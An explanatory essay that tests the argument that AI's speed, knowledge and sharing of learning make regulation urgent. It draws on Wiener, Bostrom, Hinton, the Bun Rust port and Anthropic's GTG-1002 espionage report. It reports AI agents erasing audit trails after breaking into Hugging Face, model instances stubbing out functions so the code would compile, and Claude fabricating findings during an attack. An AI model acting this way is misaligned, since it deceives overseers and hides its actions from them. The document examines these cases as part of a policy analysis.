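# Do AI's advantages in speed, knowledge and communication justify urgent regulation?

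## The argument and its terms

Governments regulate artificial intelligence (AI) by placing binding duties on the companies that build or use it, such as testing a system before release or reporting accidents. Researchers, companies and legislators disagree about how soon to impose such duties and how much evidence of harm to require first. One common argument for acting quickly starts from AI's advantages over people. AI systems write and act faster, they train on more text than anyone could read in a lifetime, and one copy of a system can pass on what it has learned to the others.

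In *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues write that AI systems "can act faster, absorb more knowledge, and communicate at higher bandwidth" than humans. Bandwidth means the amount of information that passes in a given time. The first version of the paper, *Managing AI risks in an Era of Rapid Progress* (2023), had "far higher bandwidth", but the journal *Science* published it in May 2024 without the "far". Bengio and Hinton are computer scientists who both won the Turing Award, the highest prize in their field, for work on the kind of AI they now warn about. Later in the paper, they and their colleagues write that the world urgently needs institutions to enforce standards on AI. Getting from the comparison to that conclusion takes several further steps, and people who reject the conclusion disagree with different ones.

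### Basic terms

A model is a trained AI program, such as GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023 to run its chatbot ChatGPT. A model stores what it has learned in its weights, a long list of numbers. Training repeatedly makes small changes to the weights until, for example, "Paris" becomes the likely next word after "the capital of France is", without anyone entering that fact directly. Copying the weights therefore copies the model and everything it has learned.

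Models read and write text in tokens. A token is about three quarters of an English word on average, so a 300-word email is about 400 tokens. An instance is one running copy of a model. When two people question the same chatbot at the same time, two instances with identical weights answer them. Thousands of instances can run at once.

An agent is a model that carries out a task in many steps by using tools such as a browser or a code editor. Given a destination and a budget, an agent might search several airline sites, compare fares and fill in the booking form. In an interview for RNZ's *Artificial intelligence found to be 'superior to biological intelligence'* (2024), Hinton pointed out that nobody can micromanage an agent and still get much use out of it. Someone travelling to another hemisphere makes reaching the airport a subgoal, and can work on that without worrying about the rest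 of the plan. Agents need subgoals too, and may create some that their users never intended.

A frontier developer is a company, such as OpenAI, that trains the most capable AI models of the day. Human oversight is people's ability to notice what a system does, understand it, and stop or correct it in time. A rule's lead time is the time between the start of work on it and the day it first becomes binding.

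### The six premises

Written out in full, the argument needs six premises. Each appears here with the point that critics deny.

1. AI systems work faster than people. Critics rarely dispute the speed itself, but they deny that it counts for much where somebody still has to check the work.
2. AI systems absorb more knowledge than people. Critics grant the enormous intake and deny that a model can use all of it the way an expert would.
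3. AI systems share knowledge more efficiently than people. Critics deny that this is new or that it gives working systems anything like a common mind, since computers have copied files for decades.
4. People therefore cannot oversee AI systems by present means. Critics deny the "therefore", because people already supervise many machines that outpace them.
5. Failures of oversight could be grave and hard to reverse. Critics deny that the damage would last: Yann LeCun, a well-known advocate of openly released models, expects the "good guys" to win every time, as Hinton described his view to RNZ.
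6. Rules take longer to prepare than the danger takes to arrive. Critics who think that today's systems lack something fundamental deny this, since they expect the danger late or never.

The conclusion is that regulation is urgent.

In ordinary speech, "urgent" often means no more than "important". Here, a rule is urgent if waiting for more evidence would probably do more harm than acting before the evidence arrives. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the science by more than 100 experts, chaired by Bengio, describes an "evidence dilemma" in which governments that act early may entrench rules that do not work, and governments that wait may leave people exposed. The review makes no policy recommendations, but Bengio and colleagues argue elsewhere that being unprepared is far worse than preparing too soon. They base this on the scale of the risks and do not estimate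 the harm in either case.

Premise 6 compares the time needed to put a law in place with the time left before the danger arrives. Suppose a law takes four years. If the danger is ten years away, legislators can study the matter for six years and still be ready. If it is three years away, even a law begun today will come a year late, so someone has to shorten the process or find a stopgap. This is presumably why Bengio and colleagues ask for requirements that take effect automatically when AI reaches set capability levels, and for detailed company commitments to cover the period before regulation is complete.

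The argument also assumes that the rules in question would reduce the danger, but this is not among its six premises. Someone could accept all six and still oppose a particular bill as useless.

### Where the argument came from

The expectation that machines will overtake people is much older than chatbots. In a 1951 talk, the British mathematician Turing predicted that machines would learn from experience and in time surpass our "feeble powers". The worry about oversight has a separate origin that is more useful here. Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, argued that machines could escape human correction even if they were no smarter than people.

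Norbert Wiener was the mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in organisms and machines. He started from the fact that machines act far faster than people over a limited range of tasks. A person may be able to understand what a machine is doing, but only long after it has finished, when even correct criticism is useless. In one of Wiener's examples, the owner of a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity may go bankrupt over a huge stock of unsaleable bottles before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier.

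The owner can stop the factory at any time, but this power is of little use because he lacks the information to know when to use it. Wiener compared this condition to ataxia, in which a patient's muscles may be sound but the patient cannot stand because they send back no signals about their position. His essay made premises 1, 4 and 5 more than sixty years ago, even though it rated the human brain far above the machines of its day in the higher areas of logic.

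In chapter 3 of *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, distinguished three forms of superintelligence, which the reading guide *Superintelligence 5* summarises. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, only much faster, so the outside world would seem very slow to it. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects. It is especially good at tasks that divide into parts, and it improves with more members or better organisation. A quality superintelligence can carry out intellectual tasks that people in practice cannot. Pablo and Leo, in the online encyclopedia entry *Quality superintelligence*, specify that it must also be at least as fast as a typical human mind, though speed is not what distinguishes it.

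Bostrom's scheme fits the six premises only loosely. Premise 1 resembles a weak form of speed superintelligence, and premise 3 resembles a weak form of collective superintelligence. Premise 2 has no counterpart, since a system could store many facts and still be slow and not very intelligent. Quality superintelligence, the form people seem to fear most, is not among the premises.

Hinton had long thought computer models weaker than the brain, MIT Sloan reported from a 2023 conference. He told RNZ that he changed his mind at the beginning of that year, while working on the engineering problem of making AI use less energy. Gardels, the editor of *Noema*, instead links the change to the release of GPT-4. The two accounts are compatible. The University of Toronto's *Geoffrey Hinton fields questions from scholars, students during academic talk* reports that Hinton cited both the rapid advance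 of chatbots and the ease with which digital systems copy themselves and share information.

Hinton's talk on 27 October 2023, "Will digital intelligence replace biological intelligence?", made an argument that depends on how a computer stores what it learns. Engineers design digital computers to follow a program exactly. This takes a great deal of electricity and very precise manufacture, but it guarantees that any suitable machine will run the same program with the same result. Hinton observed that a computer that learns what to do may not need this guarantee. Engineers could build it from low-power analog circuits, which compute with continuously varying quantities such as voltages, and let it exploit the quirks of its own hardware.

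Such a machine saves energy, but what it learns is useful only on its own hardware and is lost when that hardware fails. Hinton calls this mortal computation, and brains work this way. A new machine can learn from an older one only by imitating its outputs, which Hinton describes as slow and painful. A digital model is immortal by comparison, because its weights can run on any suitable machine. Thousands of copies can also train on different data and pool what they learn by averaging the changes to their weights, which is called weight sharing.

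*The Predictive Forward-Forward Algorithm* (2023), a technical paper on brain-like learning methods, considers the same trade-off but focuses on AI's rising energy use. It treats the loss of easy copying as something engineers might reasonably accept to save energy. Hinton had also been looking for such a saving, but he concluded that the more energy-intensive kind of computation was better.

From there he inferred, in hedged terms, that digital computation is probably far better than brains at acquiring knowledge and may soon be much more intelligent than people. The contrast in hardware does explain why copies of a model can pool what they learn and people cannot, but it is a further claim that the pooled knowledge will add up to greater intelligence. In Toronto he called the prospect of machines taking over his "best guess".

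Even if a guess of this kind were correct, it would not show which law to pass. Hinton's abstract ends with a research question, how to ensure that digital intelligences never want to take control. The Decoder (2023) reported that he had no specific solution in mind in May 2023. The following March, he told RNZ that he wanted legislation on two things, labels on fake videos and something like a Geneva Convention for battle robots. Neither proposal has much to do with how copies of a model share what they learn.

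In their joint paper of October 2023, Bengio and colleagues call for a full programme of regulation, but they do not base this on AI's advantages alone. They cite speed, knowledge and bandwidth only to support the point that AI progress has no fundamental reason to stop at the human level. Their case for rules draws on other claims: training often fails to capture what developers intend, tests can reveal a dangerous capability but cannot rule one out, and competition may force companies to cut back on expensive human checks.

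Hinton's demands have since become broader and more pressing. Malay Mail's *‘Like a car with no steering wheel’* (2026) reported that he called for strict regulation at a conference in Geneva in April 2026. He now also wants an independent authority to vet models before release. Asked in September how long Congress had to act, he answered "Maybe a year, but not much more than a year", according to NDTV Profit's *'Godfather of AI’ Geoffrey Hinton Warns Congress To Act* (2026). This answer adds a time limit to premise 6, but the time limit doesn't follow from the distinction between mortal and immortal computation.

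### Two distinctions

The number depends on the pace of development, meaning how fast new systems become more capable. This is different from speed of operation, which is how fast a given system reads, writes and acts, measured for example by the seconds a model takes to write 400 tokens. On the pace of development, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* reports that at the end of 2025, AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, up from less than ten minutes a year earlier. Those are the times a person would need, used to measure the size of the task, and an agent might finish the half-hour task in two minutes or in two hours.

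Premise 1 is about how fast AI operates, and premise 6 is about how fast it develops. Either could be true without the other. A pocket calculator does arithmetic faster than any accountant, but legislatures are not rushing to regulate calculators, because next year's will do the same sums. If AI models worked no faster than a clerk but each new version could do much harder tasks, premise 1 would be false of them, and lawmakers might still have very little time. So a measurement of tokens per second does not by itself show that a rule is urgent.

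If AI helps to build AI, its speed of operation can also speed up its development. Bengio and colleagues noted in 2023 that developers were using AI to automate programming and data collection, and Hinton told reporters after his September briefing that AI is now "designing better AI". Researchers would need to measure how large this effect is, since scarce chips or slow experiments can also delay a project.

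The other distinction is between an advantage in one dimension and overall superiority. Bostrom's speed superintelligence does everything a human mind does, but faster. Present systems are uneven. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls them "jagged" and found that they perform at gold-medal level on International Mathematical Olympiad questions but have trouble counting the objects in a picture. Premises 1 to 3 could all be true of such a system even if it is not a superintelligence of any kind.

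In *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, Bengio responds to the objection that current AI is far from human intelligence and has no intentions. He argues that a powerful system could be catastrophically dangerous without surpassing people at everything, as long as it could manipulate or pay them to do what it cannot. Wiener's argument requires even less capability, since the bottle factory in his example has almost no intelligence.

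Two different arguments therefore lead to premise 4. Hinton's depends on overall superiority. He argues that machines will become more intelligent than people, and that he knows of no case in which less intelligent things control more intelligent ones. Jagged performance is a fair reply to this argument while it lasts. Wiener's argument depends only on whether a system can do lasting damage before anyone notices and understands, which people can check case by case. OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in the summer of 2026 and, according to NDTV Profit, also tried to erase the audit trails that would have shown their supervisors what they had done. Agents can do these things without being better than people at everything.

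## Speed: how much faster AI systems work

Premise 1 is that AI systems work faster than people. The speed at which chatbots produce text is some evidence for this, but "faster" can refer to several measurements, and a system that does well on one can do badly on another.

### Four ways to time a model

The delay before the first response is the time between the end of a request and the first visible word of the answer. A model has to process the request before it can reply, and many models also write out intermediate working that the user doesn't see. If a model writes 6,000 tokens of working at 100 tokens a second, the user waits a minute for the answer to begin. A person would usually start to answer the same question within a second or two, so people are often faster on this measure.

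Output speed is the number of tokens a model writes per second once it has started. Models generally read faster than they write. The hardware can process many tokens of a request at once, but each token of the answer depends on the tokens before it, so the model has to produce them one at a time.

The time to finish a whole task runs from the assignment to a usable result. It includes loading web pages, running programs, waiting for other people and correcting mistakes. The research organisation METR publishes "time horizons", which measure the size of tasks instead.

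Parallel work is the total amount that all running instances of an AI system get done in a given time. A company with enough chips can start a thousand instances at once, whereas hiring a thousand people takes months.

A model can do better than another on one of these measures and worse on a different one. Suppose one model writes 200 tokens a second but needs 12,000 tokens to solve a problem, and another writes 50 a second but needs only 1,000. The first writes four times as fast but takes 60 seconds to solve the problem, while the second takes 20. Companies that run models can also process many users' requests together on the same chips, which produces more text in total but slows each user's answer. Running many instances in parallel speeds up a job only if the job can be divided. A thousand instances can translate a thousand documents in roughly the time one instance needs for one document,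 but they can't write a proof a thousand times faster if every step depends on the one before.

### How fast people read and act

*How many words do we read per minute?* (Brysbaert, 2019) combined 190 studies with 18,573 participants and estimated that adults silently read English non-fiction at 238 words a minute. They read fiction faster, at 260 words a minute, because its words are shorter on average. According to Education Progress, most adults read non-fiction at 175 to 300 words a minute, and the upper limit is about 800 even with an optimised print size.

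At three quarters of a word per token, a model that writes 100 tokens a second produces 75 words a second, or 4,500 words a minute. This is about 19 times the average reading speed and more than five times the upper limit.

Comparing the model's writing speed with human reading speed understates its advantage, because people write much more slowly than they read. Zimmer (2024), in *The New York Times*, cites a Finnish study of 168,000 volunteers who typed 51 words a minute on average. The same model writes about 88 times faster than that.

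*The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) measures human activities in bits per second, a unit that covers activities words per minute cannot, such as playing a computer game or memorising a pack of cards. A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Twenty such questions can single out one item among about a million (20 twos multiplied together), which is why the game Twenty Questions works.

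Their main example is an expert typist who copies a manuscript at 120 words a minute. At five characters to a word, that is ten characters a second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, so the typist transmits about 10 bits a second. Typists rely on this predictability and slow down sharply when typing random characters.

To test whether the fingers hold the mind back, Zheng and Meister looked at competitors who study a scrambled Rubik's cube and then solve it blindfolded. The cube has about 4.3 × 10^19 possible arrangements, or roughly 2^65, so memorising one means taking in 65 bits. One record holder memorised the cube in about 5.5 seconds, a rate of 11.8 bits a second, with hardly any movement. The record for memorising a shuffled deck of cards comes to about 18 bits a second, and the record for strings of binary digits to about 5. Professional players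 of the video game StarCraft manage 10 bits a second.

The human senses take in about a billion bits a second, a hundred million times the 10 bits a second that come out in behaviour. Zheng and Meister regard this ratio as unexplained. The figure of 10 is only an order-of-magnitude estimate, as they also list 39 bits a second for speech and 28 to 45 for reading.

They answer several objections. The first is that some people seem to have photographic memories, but anyone who really had one would win every memory contest, and the champions stay near 10 bits a second. The second is that the world looks richly detailed at a glance, but people see fine detail only near the point they are looking at. The third is that the brain absorbs a great deal unconsciously. They respond with the example of kittens raised among vertical stripes, whose visual systems adapted to edges in a 40-degree range of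 directions instead of the full 180. Even a kitten that adapted perfectly would have learned only log2(180/40), or about two bits.

This leaves out a large part of what nervous systems do. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) recounts Sauerbrei and Pruszynski's objection that the limit seems to fit only deliberate thinking. They argue that people control their movements largely without conscious thought, and that this work occupies most of the nerve cells in the brain and spinal cord and carries most of the information. Someone who trips and recovers, for example, makes many fast corrections without deciding on any of them. But Sauerbrei told Zimmer that he found the case for conscious tasks convincing. The low figure therefore seems fair for comparing people with chatbots, which do the kind of work people do deliberately, though it would be badly misleading for a comparison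 with robots.

The number also measures only how much uncertainty about the outcome of a task a person removes per second, as *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) explains. It counts which keys a typist presses but not how hard. A jury's verdict of "guilty" after a week of deliberation counts as at most one bit. By the same method, a model that writes 100 tokens a second produces roughly 375 bits a second, about 37 times the expert typist's rate. But a false sentence adds as many bits as a true one, so the rate is a poor measure of how much useful work the model does.

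### Half a million lines in eleven days

Output speed matters more if it shortens whole tasks. The most detailed recent case is the conversion of Bun, a widely used tool for running JavaScript programs, from the programming language Zig to Rust. Bun's creator describes it in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026). Bun had 535,496 lines of Zig, which leaves programmers to manage memory by hand, and it suffered from crashes and memory leaks. Rust rejects many such faults before a program can run.

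Sumner used a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5, a model made by Anthropic. He spent about three hours working out translation rules with the model, tried them on three files, and then started the whole conversion. About 50 automated workflows ran over 11 days in May 2026. In a typical workflow, one instance wrote or repaired a piece of code, two others saw only the result and looked for reasons it was wrong, and a fourth applied the corrections. About 64 instances ran at a time, writing 1,300 lines a minute at their peak. The model use would have cost about $165,000 at list prices.

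Sumner thinks three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year. If so, the port was about 33 times faster in calendar time, with one engineer supervising instead of three writing the code. Nobody tested this estimate, and Sumner discloses that he works at Anthropic, which acquired Bun in December 2025. But the port did produce a working program. It passed Bun's full set of tests on six platforms, with none skipped or deleted, and Willison (2026) found signs of the new version in his own copy of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool.

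Writing the code took about two of the 11 days, according to The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* At 1,300 lines a minute, the instances could have written the 1,009,272 lines added by the finished change in about 13 hours, or 5% of the project's time. When the writing phase ended, none of the code worked. Rust's compiler, which turns code into something a computer can run, reported about 16,000 errors by Sumner's count. (The Pragmatic Engineer gives 1,600, apparently a slip.) After the instances fixed those, 972 test files still failed, and reducing that number to 23 took two more days.

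Sumner reports 690 million output tokens before the merge, or about 726 a second over the 11 days. If the tokens were English prose, it would take about 137 people reading day and night to keep up. But each of the 64 instances averaged only about 11 tokens a second, or roughly 500 words a minute, which is about twice as fast as a person reads. So most of the project's speed came from parallel work. The instances presumably spent much of their time reading code and waiting for programs to run.

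Two minutes into the first full run, the parallel instances were undoing one another's changes because they shared one copy of the project. The disk was too small to give each its own copy, and one slow search command could stall all reading and writing for minutes. When told to make the code compile, some instances replaced the faulty functions with empty placeholders. Sumner noticed these problems and rewrote the instructions. He had to watch the workflows for most of the 11 days.

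The project also suited AI unusually well. The old program defined exactly what the new one should do, and Bun already had a test suite, written in a third language, that made more than a million checks on each of the main platforms. A computer could therefore find most mistakes without anyone reading the code, but it missed some. Sumner lists 19 known regressions (things that used to work and stopped working) and says his team has fixed them all.

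Eight weeks after the merge, the Rust version was still available only as a preview build. The team had used the time for 11 rounds of security review and more automated testing. The project is still an achievement, but its speed would seem much less extraordinary if it were timed from the first line of code to a general release, rather than as 11 days.

### Several requests a second

The other case is a cyberattack, described in Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). Anthropic detected it in mid-September 2025 and attributes it with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group it calls GTG-1002. The group used Claude Code against roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies and government agencies, and broke into a handful of them.

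Anthropic estimates that the AI carried out 80 to 90% of the tactical work. People chose the targets and approved the important steps, perhaps four to six times in each campaign. In one example in the report, the model works for one to four hours, and the human operator then reviews and approves its findings in two to ten minutes. In another, the model works for two to six hours, and the operator's review and approval take five to twenty minutes.

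At its peak the system made thousands of requests, often several a second. Anthropic had first announced "thousands of requests per second" and corrected the error a day later. Ordinary software has long been able to send thousands of requests a second, so the original figure would have been impressive only for its volume. Several a second is modest for a computer, but the model was also deciding what to do next, and no human hacker could do that at such a rate.

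Claude also frequently overstated its findings and sometimes made them up. For example, it reported passwords that did not work and presented public information as a secret discovery. The attackers therefore had to check its results carefully, which Anthropic calls an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. It is unclear how much time they lost this way. Taking ten minutes to approve four hours of machine work would leave little time for careful checking, so the attackers either checked the results at some other point or accepted many errors.

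All of these numbers come from the company whose product the attackers used, and it could see only what happened on its own systems. They show that a model can do hours of connected work between human decisions. The report doesn't give the campaign's total duration, so it is unclear how much faster the whole campaign was than a conventional one.

### People as plants

Some arguments about AI risk start from far larger speed differences. In *Slow motion videos as AI risk intuition pumps*, AI researcher Andrew Critch proposes introducing the danger by beginning with speed rather than a concrete story of how AI could go wrong. He had spent about twelve years trying to explain the risk to people who kept asking for one such story. Whenever he told one, they thought of a way to prevent it and concluded that there was no risk.

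He observes that transistors can fire about 10 million times faster than brain cells. He then shows a slow-motion video of people standing almost frozen as a train comes to a halt, and asks his listener to imagine a year in which AI systems everywhere decide and act 10 million times faster than humans. That year would be 10 million years for the machines. Humans would be like plants or rocks to them, and a digital civilisation might show humans no more regard than they show plants. He had tried the argument on around 30 people, half of them with the video, and thought the video led viewers to spend considerably more time working out for themselves how things could go wrong.

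The factor of 10 million comes from comparing individual parts of computers and brains. One commenter reconstructs it by dividing a processor's billion cycles a second by a neuron's roughly 100 firings a second. But a language model needs billions of arithmetic operations for each token, so transistor speed is a poor measure of how fast the model thinks. A model that writes 100 tokens a second works 19 times as fast as a person reads. It would therefore get 19 subjective years in one calendar year, if reading speed is a fair measure of subjective time at all. Running a million copies would add an enormous amount of work to each of those years but wouldn't make the sequence of thoughts any longer.

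The video slows events down by far less than a factor of 10 million. Another commenter calculates from the camera's frame rate that the factor is about 26. This happens to be close to the factor of 19 in the worked example, so the video's picture of slow but still moving people may be a better guide to current models than the argument it illustrates.

Critch's thought experiment also assumes that machines would act as fast as they think, without waiting for people or physical processes. Several replies to the post dispute this. Faster thinking doesn't speed up motors or chemical reactions, and the energy needed to move an object rises with the square of its velocity, so a drone that flew 100 times faster would need about 10,000 times the energy. An AI that wanted to persuade or hire people would have to wait for them to answer. One commenter finds this more worrying than reassuring, because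 it gives an advantage to systems that can work without people and to people who delegate more of their decisions to machines. Critch concedes that speed is neither necessary nor sufficient for danger.

### What the slow part does to the whole

A formula from computer engineering shows how much waiting matters. Amdahl's law, named after the computer designer Gene Amdahl, gives the overall gain when only part of a job gets faster. If a share p of the original time runs s times faster and the rest stays as it was, the whole job runs S times faster, where

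S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p / s)

Suppose a job takes 100 hours and an AI system does 80 hours of the work 50 times faster. Those 80 hours shrink to 1.6, so the whole job takes 21.6 hours and the overall speed-up is 100 / 21.6, or about 4.6. Replacing the factor of 50 with Critch's 10 million would raise the overall speed-up only to about 5, because the other 20 hours of work would take as long as before.

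| Share of the job that AI speeds up | Whole job, if that share runs 50 times faster | Whole job, if that share takes no time |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.0 times faster | 2 times faster |
| 80% | 4.6 times faster | 5 times faster |
| 95% | 14.5 times faster | 20 times faster |
| 99% | 33.6 times faster | 100 times faster |

The share p usually matters more than the speed s. If AI did its part of the Bun port 50 times faster than people would have, then a 33-fold overall gain means that people still did only about 1% of the original year's work at their usual pace. That is believable for a mechanical translation with a complete set of tests, but it would be hard to believe for most office work, where someone has to find out what the customer wants and get colleagues to agree.

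Software development in general looks much more like the upper rows. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180%, but the number of finished versions released to users rose by only 30%, and downloads showed no corresponding increase (MIT Sloan, *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*, September 2026).

If coding became 2.8 times faster and releases came 1.3 times faster, Amdahl's formula gives a rough estimate that coding had made up about 36% of the time it takes to produce a release. This can't be taken literally, because the findings concern quantities rather than durations, and the 180% increase used for coding is the top of a range. Some of the extra activity may also have been of little value. But the estimate gives a sense of how much other work lies between writing code and releasing it, and why a large gain in coding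 speed can bring only a small gain for customers.

Amdahl's law assumes a fixed job, so it leaves out one benefit of speed, which is that people can take on projects they otherwise wouldn't attempt. The port took 11 days, and Sumner writes that his team would never have spent a year on it and would have gone on fixing bugs one at a time.

The law also treats the slow part as fixed, though people can often choose to shorten it. Sumner replaced most of the human reading of a million lines with tests and with AI instances that reviewed one another's work, though he read a lot of the code himself. The attackers in GTG-1002 cut their own part down to a few brief approvals. They could do this because a failed break-in had few consequences for them and a handful of successes among 30 targets was apparently enough. A hospital could not accept that success rate in its prescriptions, so it could not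 cut human review as far.

So premise 1 is true of output speed, since a model producing 100 tokens a second is faster than any reader or typist, and of parallel work, for which people have no equivalent. It is often false of the delay before the first response. For whole tasks, the advantage is large when a computer can check the result or people tolerate errors. It shrinks to a small multiple when a person has to understand and approve the work, or when something physical has to move. Critics are right that speed counts for less when somebody has to check the work, but this also gives people in a hurry a reason to check less.

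## Knowledge absorption: how much AI systems take in and can use

Premise 2 is that AI systems absorb more knowledge than people, and the dispute is over how much of it they can use. The attackers in the GTG-1002 campaign, for example, did not have to teach Claude how computer networks work, because it had learned that in training, from the same text that covered tax law and medieval history. What a model can do with a piece of knowledge depends partly on how the model learned it.

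### Training, reading and looking things up

If an airline changes its refund rules, it could have its chatbot's model trained on the new ones. The new rules would then be part of the model's weights and last as long as the weights do. But training is slow and imprecise. The old rules are also in the weights, and the airline has no single entry to delete.

The airline could instead put the new rules into the model's context, which is everything the model is given to read when it writes an answer, such as its instructions, the conversation so far and any attached documents. The model can then quote the rules accurately, but its weights don't change, so the airline has to supply the rules again in the next conversation.

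Or the airline could give the model a search tool to look up the rules when a customer asks. The search results go into the context and last no longer than anything else there. The airline can update its rules page at any time, and a customer can open it to check the answer. But the model may search badly, or answer from its weights without searching.

Models often combine all three. In Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), a test on unsolved mathematical problems, each model used what it had learned in training, read the problem in its context and could search an offline library of 476,000 mathematics papers. If the average paper is 20,000 tokens long, the library would contain about 9.5 billion tokens. No current model can fit that much in its context, so finding the right paper was part of the task.

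### Tens of thousands of reading lifetimes

At Brysbaert's average of 238 words a minute, someone who reads for two hours a day reads 28,560 words daily. Over 60 years, that is about 625 million words, or a little over 0.8 billion tokens, an amount few people reach.

Companies rarely disclose how much text their best models trained on. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) lists the amount of training data for each model in the study, but the figures for GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and Grok 3 are given as "unknown". For Llama 3.1, whose weights Meta published in 2024, it lists 15.6 trillion tokens. That is about 18,700 reading lifetimes, and a person reading day and night at average speed would need more than 93,000 years to finish. Alibaba reported 36 trillion tokens for its Qwen3 models in 2025, or about 43,000 lifetimes.

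These ratios are rough because some of the training text is program code or near-copies of the same web pages, and because people also learn a great deal from conversation and practice. But even if nine tenths of Llama's text were worthless, the rest would take almost 1,900 lifetimes to read.

However, a model doesn't keep everything it takes in. At one bit per character, the figure Zheng and Meister use for English, a token carries about 3.75 bits. Llama 3.1's training text would come to about 58 trillion bits even if perfectly compressed. The largest version has 405 billion weights. At the usual 16 bits each, they hold about 6.5 trillion bits, a ninth as much. Repetition narrows the gap, because the thousandth copy of a page adds no new information. Still, the model must lose a lot, and it is more likely to lose a fact that appeared on one obscure page than one that appeared on thousands.

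This helps to explain why models make things up. Hinton told RNZ that there is "no sharp line between making stuff up and remembering it". People recalling something from long ago, he said, also produce a plausible story and get many details wrong.

### Hinton's comparison and the opposite one

Hinton argues that AI models store knowledge more efficiently than the human brain. He told Fortune (2023) that the technology behind ChatGPT has between 500 billion and a trillion connections (weights), while the human brain has about 100 trillion. Yet he said GPT-4 knows "hundreds of times more" than any single person. In CBS News' *"Godfather of Artificial Intelligence" Geoffrey Hinton on the promise, risks* (2023), he concluded that a chatbot must have "a much better way of getting knowledge into those connections".

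By March 2024 Hinton was telling RNZ that GPT-4 knew thousands of times more than any one person because it had had thousands of times more experience. This is a different explanation, since a model that knows more because it has read more needn't have a better way of learning. If a model read 18,700 lifetimes' worth of text and ended up knowing 5,000 times as much as a person, it would have learned less from each page than the person did. Nobody has counted what a model or a person knows, so Hinton's multiples are best taken as impressions.

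Llama 3.1 had about 38 tokens of training text for each weight, while the lifetime reader has about 120,000 brain connections for each token read. A connection between nerve cells is not the same thing as a weight, and many of the brain's connections are used for seeing and moving. On these figures, models have far more text to learn from per connection than brains do. Hinton may be right that training stores more knowledge in each of a model's connections, but models could still be slow learners.

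Measured by how much text they are trained on, AI systems are very slow learners. BabyLM, a research project that trains language models on small amounts of text, assumes that children learn their language from fewer than about 100 million words, or about 133 million tokens. Llama 3.1 was trained on roughly 117,000 times as many tokens, and Qwen3 on 270,000 times as many. The comparison is a little unfair to the models, because a child also sees what the words refer to and can ask questions, and the models learn subjects the child doesn't, such as contract law. But these differences seem unlikely to fully explain such a large gap.

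Both comparisons can be true because one measures how much a system knows in total and the other measures how much it learns from each word. A developer can make up for inefficient learning by using more text, and has to do this only once, whereas every child has to learn to talk from the beginning.

A model's total knowledge usually matters more for human oversight, because the people who supervise the model deal only with the finished product. If a model writes a report that draws on pharmacology, German tax law and network security, no single reviewer is likely to know all three fields, so the company has to find three reviewers or take part of the report on trust.

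Efficient learning matters more when the work depends on something hardly anyone has written about. A clerk who hears once that a supplier delivers late will remember it, and a nurse may notice after one shift that a new pump behaves oddly. Training text contains thousands of pages about suppliers and pumps in general, but nothing about that supplier or that pump. In such work a supervisor can know more than the model about what matters, and for now this is one of the better arguments that people can oversee systems that have read far more than they have.

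### What a finished model can still learn

Developers normally stop changing a model's weights before they release it, and many publish a knowledge cutoff, the date its training text ends. In late October 2026, the latest published cutoff among models Epoch AI had tested was June. A model with that cutoff can discuss events in September only if it looks them up or someone tells it about them.

Some agents also keep notes. In Epoch AI's test, each model had a persistent memory where it could record what it had tried and reread it later. A commercial assistant can save a note that a client wants invoices in euros and load it into the context of the next conversation. To the user this looks like learning, and for simple facts it serves the same purpose. But notes help only if the model records the right things and finds them again, and a skill that takes months of practice is hard to write down.

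Developers can also train a model on records of its own work. Hackenburg and colleagues tried a version of this in 2025, training two Llama 3.1 models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations that AI models had held with people. The models did not become measurably more persuasive, but the share of their claims that were accurate rose by about five percentage points.

Another method worked better. The researchers used more than 56,000 conversations to train a separate model to predict how much each reply would change the listener's mind. At every turn, this model picked the best of at least 12 candidate replies. That made the Llama models 2.3 points more persuasive without changing the weights of the model that wrote the replies. On commercial models, which their developers had already trained extensively, the average gain was only 0.6 points. So a record of past successes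 isn't enough to improve a model, because someone still has to work out what a model can learn from it and how.

Fixed weights have one benefit for oversight, since a customer who uses a model in December gets the same weights that a tester examined in June. Memory and search weaken this benefit because the model's behaviour then also depends on notes and web pages the tester never saw. The benefit would disappear if the model's weights kept changing during use.

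### Exams, open problems and easy questions

Researchers have mostly tested absorbed knowledge with exam questions. GPQA Diamond consists of graduate-level science questions meant to be hard to answer even with a search engine. Humanity's Last Exam, a later and harder set, covers many more academic fields. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, now lists both under "Legacy Evaluations" in its *Intelligence Benchmarking* and includes a set called HLE-Diamond in its main index instead, probably because the leading models had become hard to tell apart on the old tests.

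High marks on such exams show that a model can find and combine what experts already know. They are weaker evidence that it can use that knowledge as experts do, because each question has a settled, written answer, and answers can leak into later models' training data.

Open problems avoid this weakness because there is no answer to leak. For Epoch AI's test, the mathematician Thomas Bloom chose 68 unsolved problems that Paul Erdős had posed or studied. He looked for problems whose solution would deserve publication in a high-level journal if a person found it. The models had to write their proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. Each model got one attempt per problem, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours of working time.

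Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) gives the results of the first run, published on 1 September. A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems. It disproved one conjecture with a counterexample in 15 hours for $218, and proved another in 16 hours for $247. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none.

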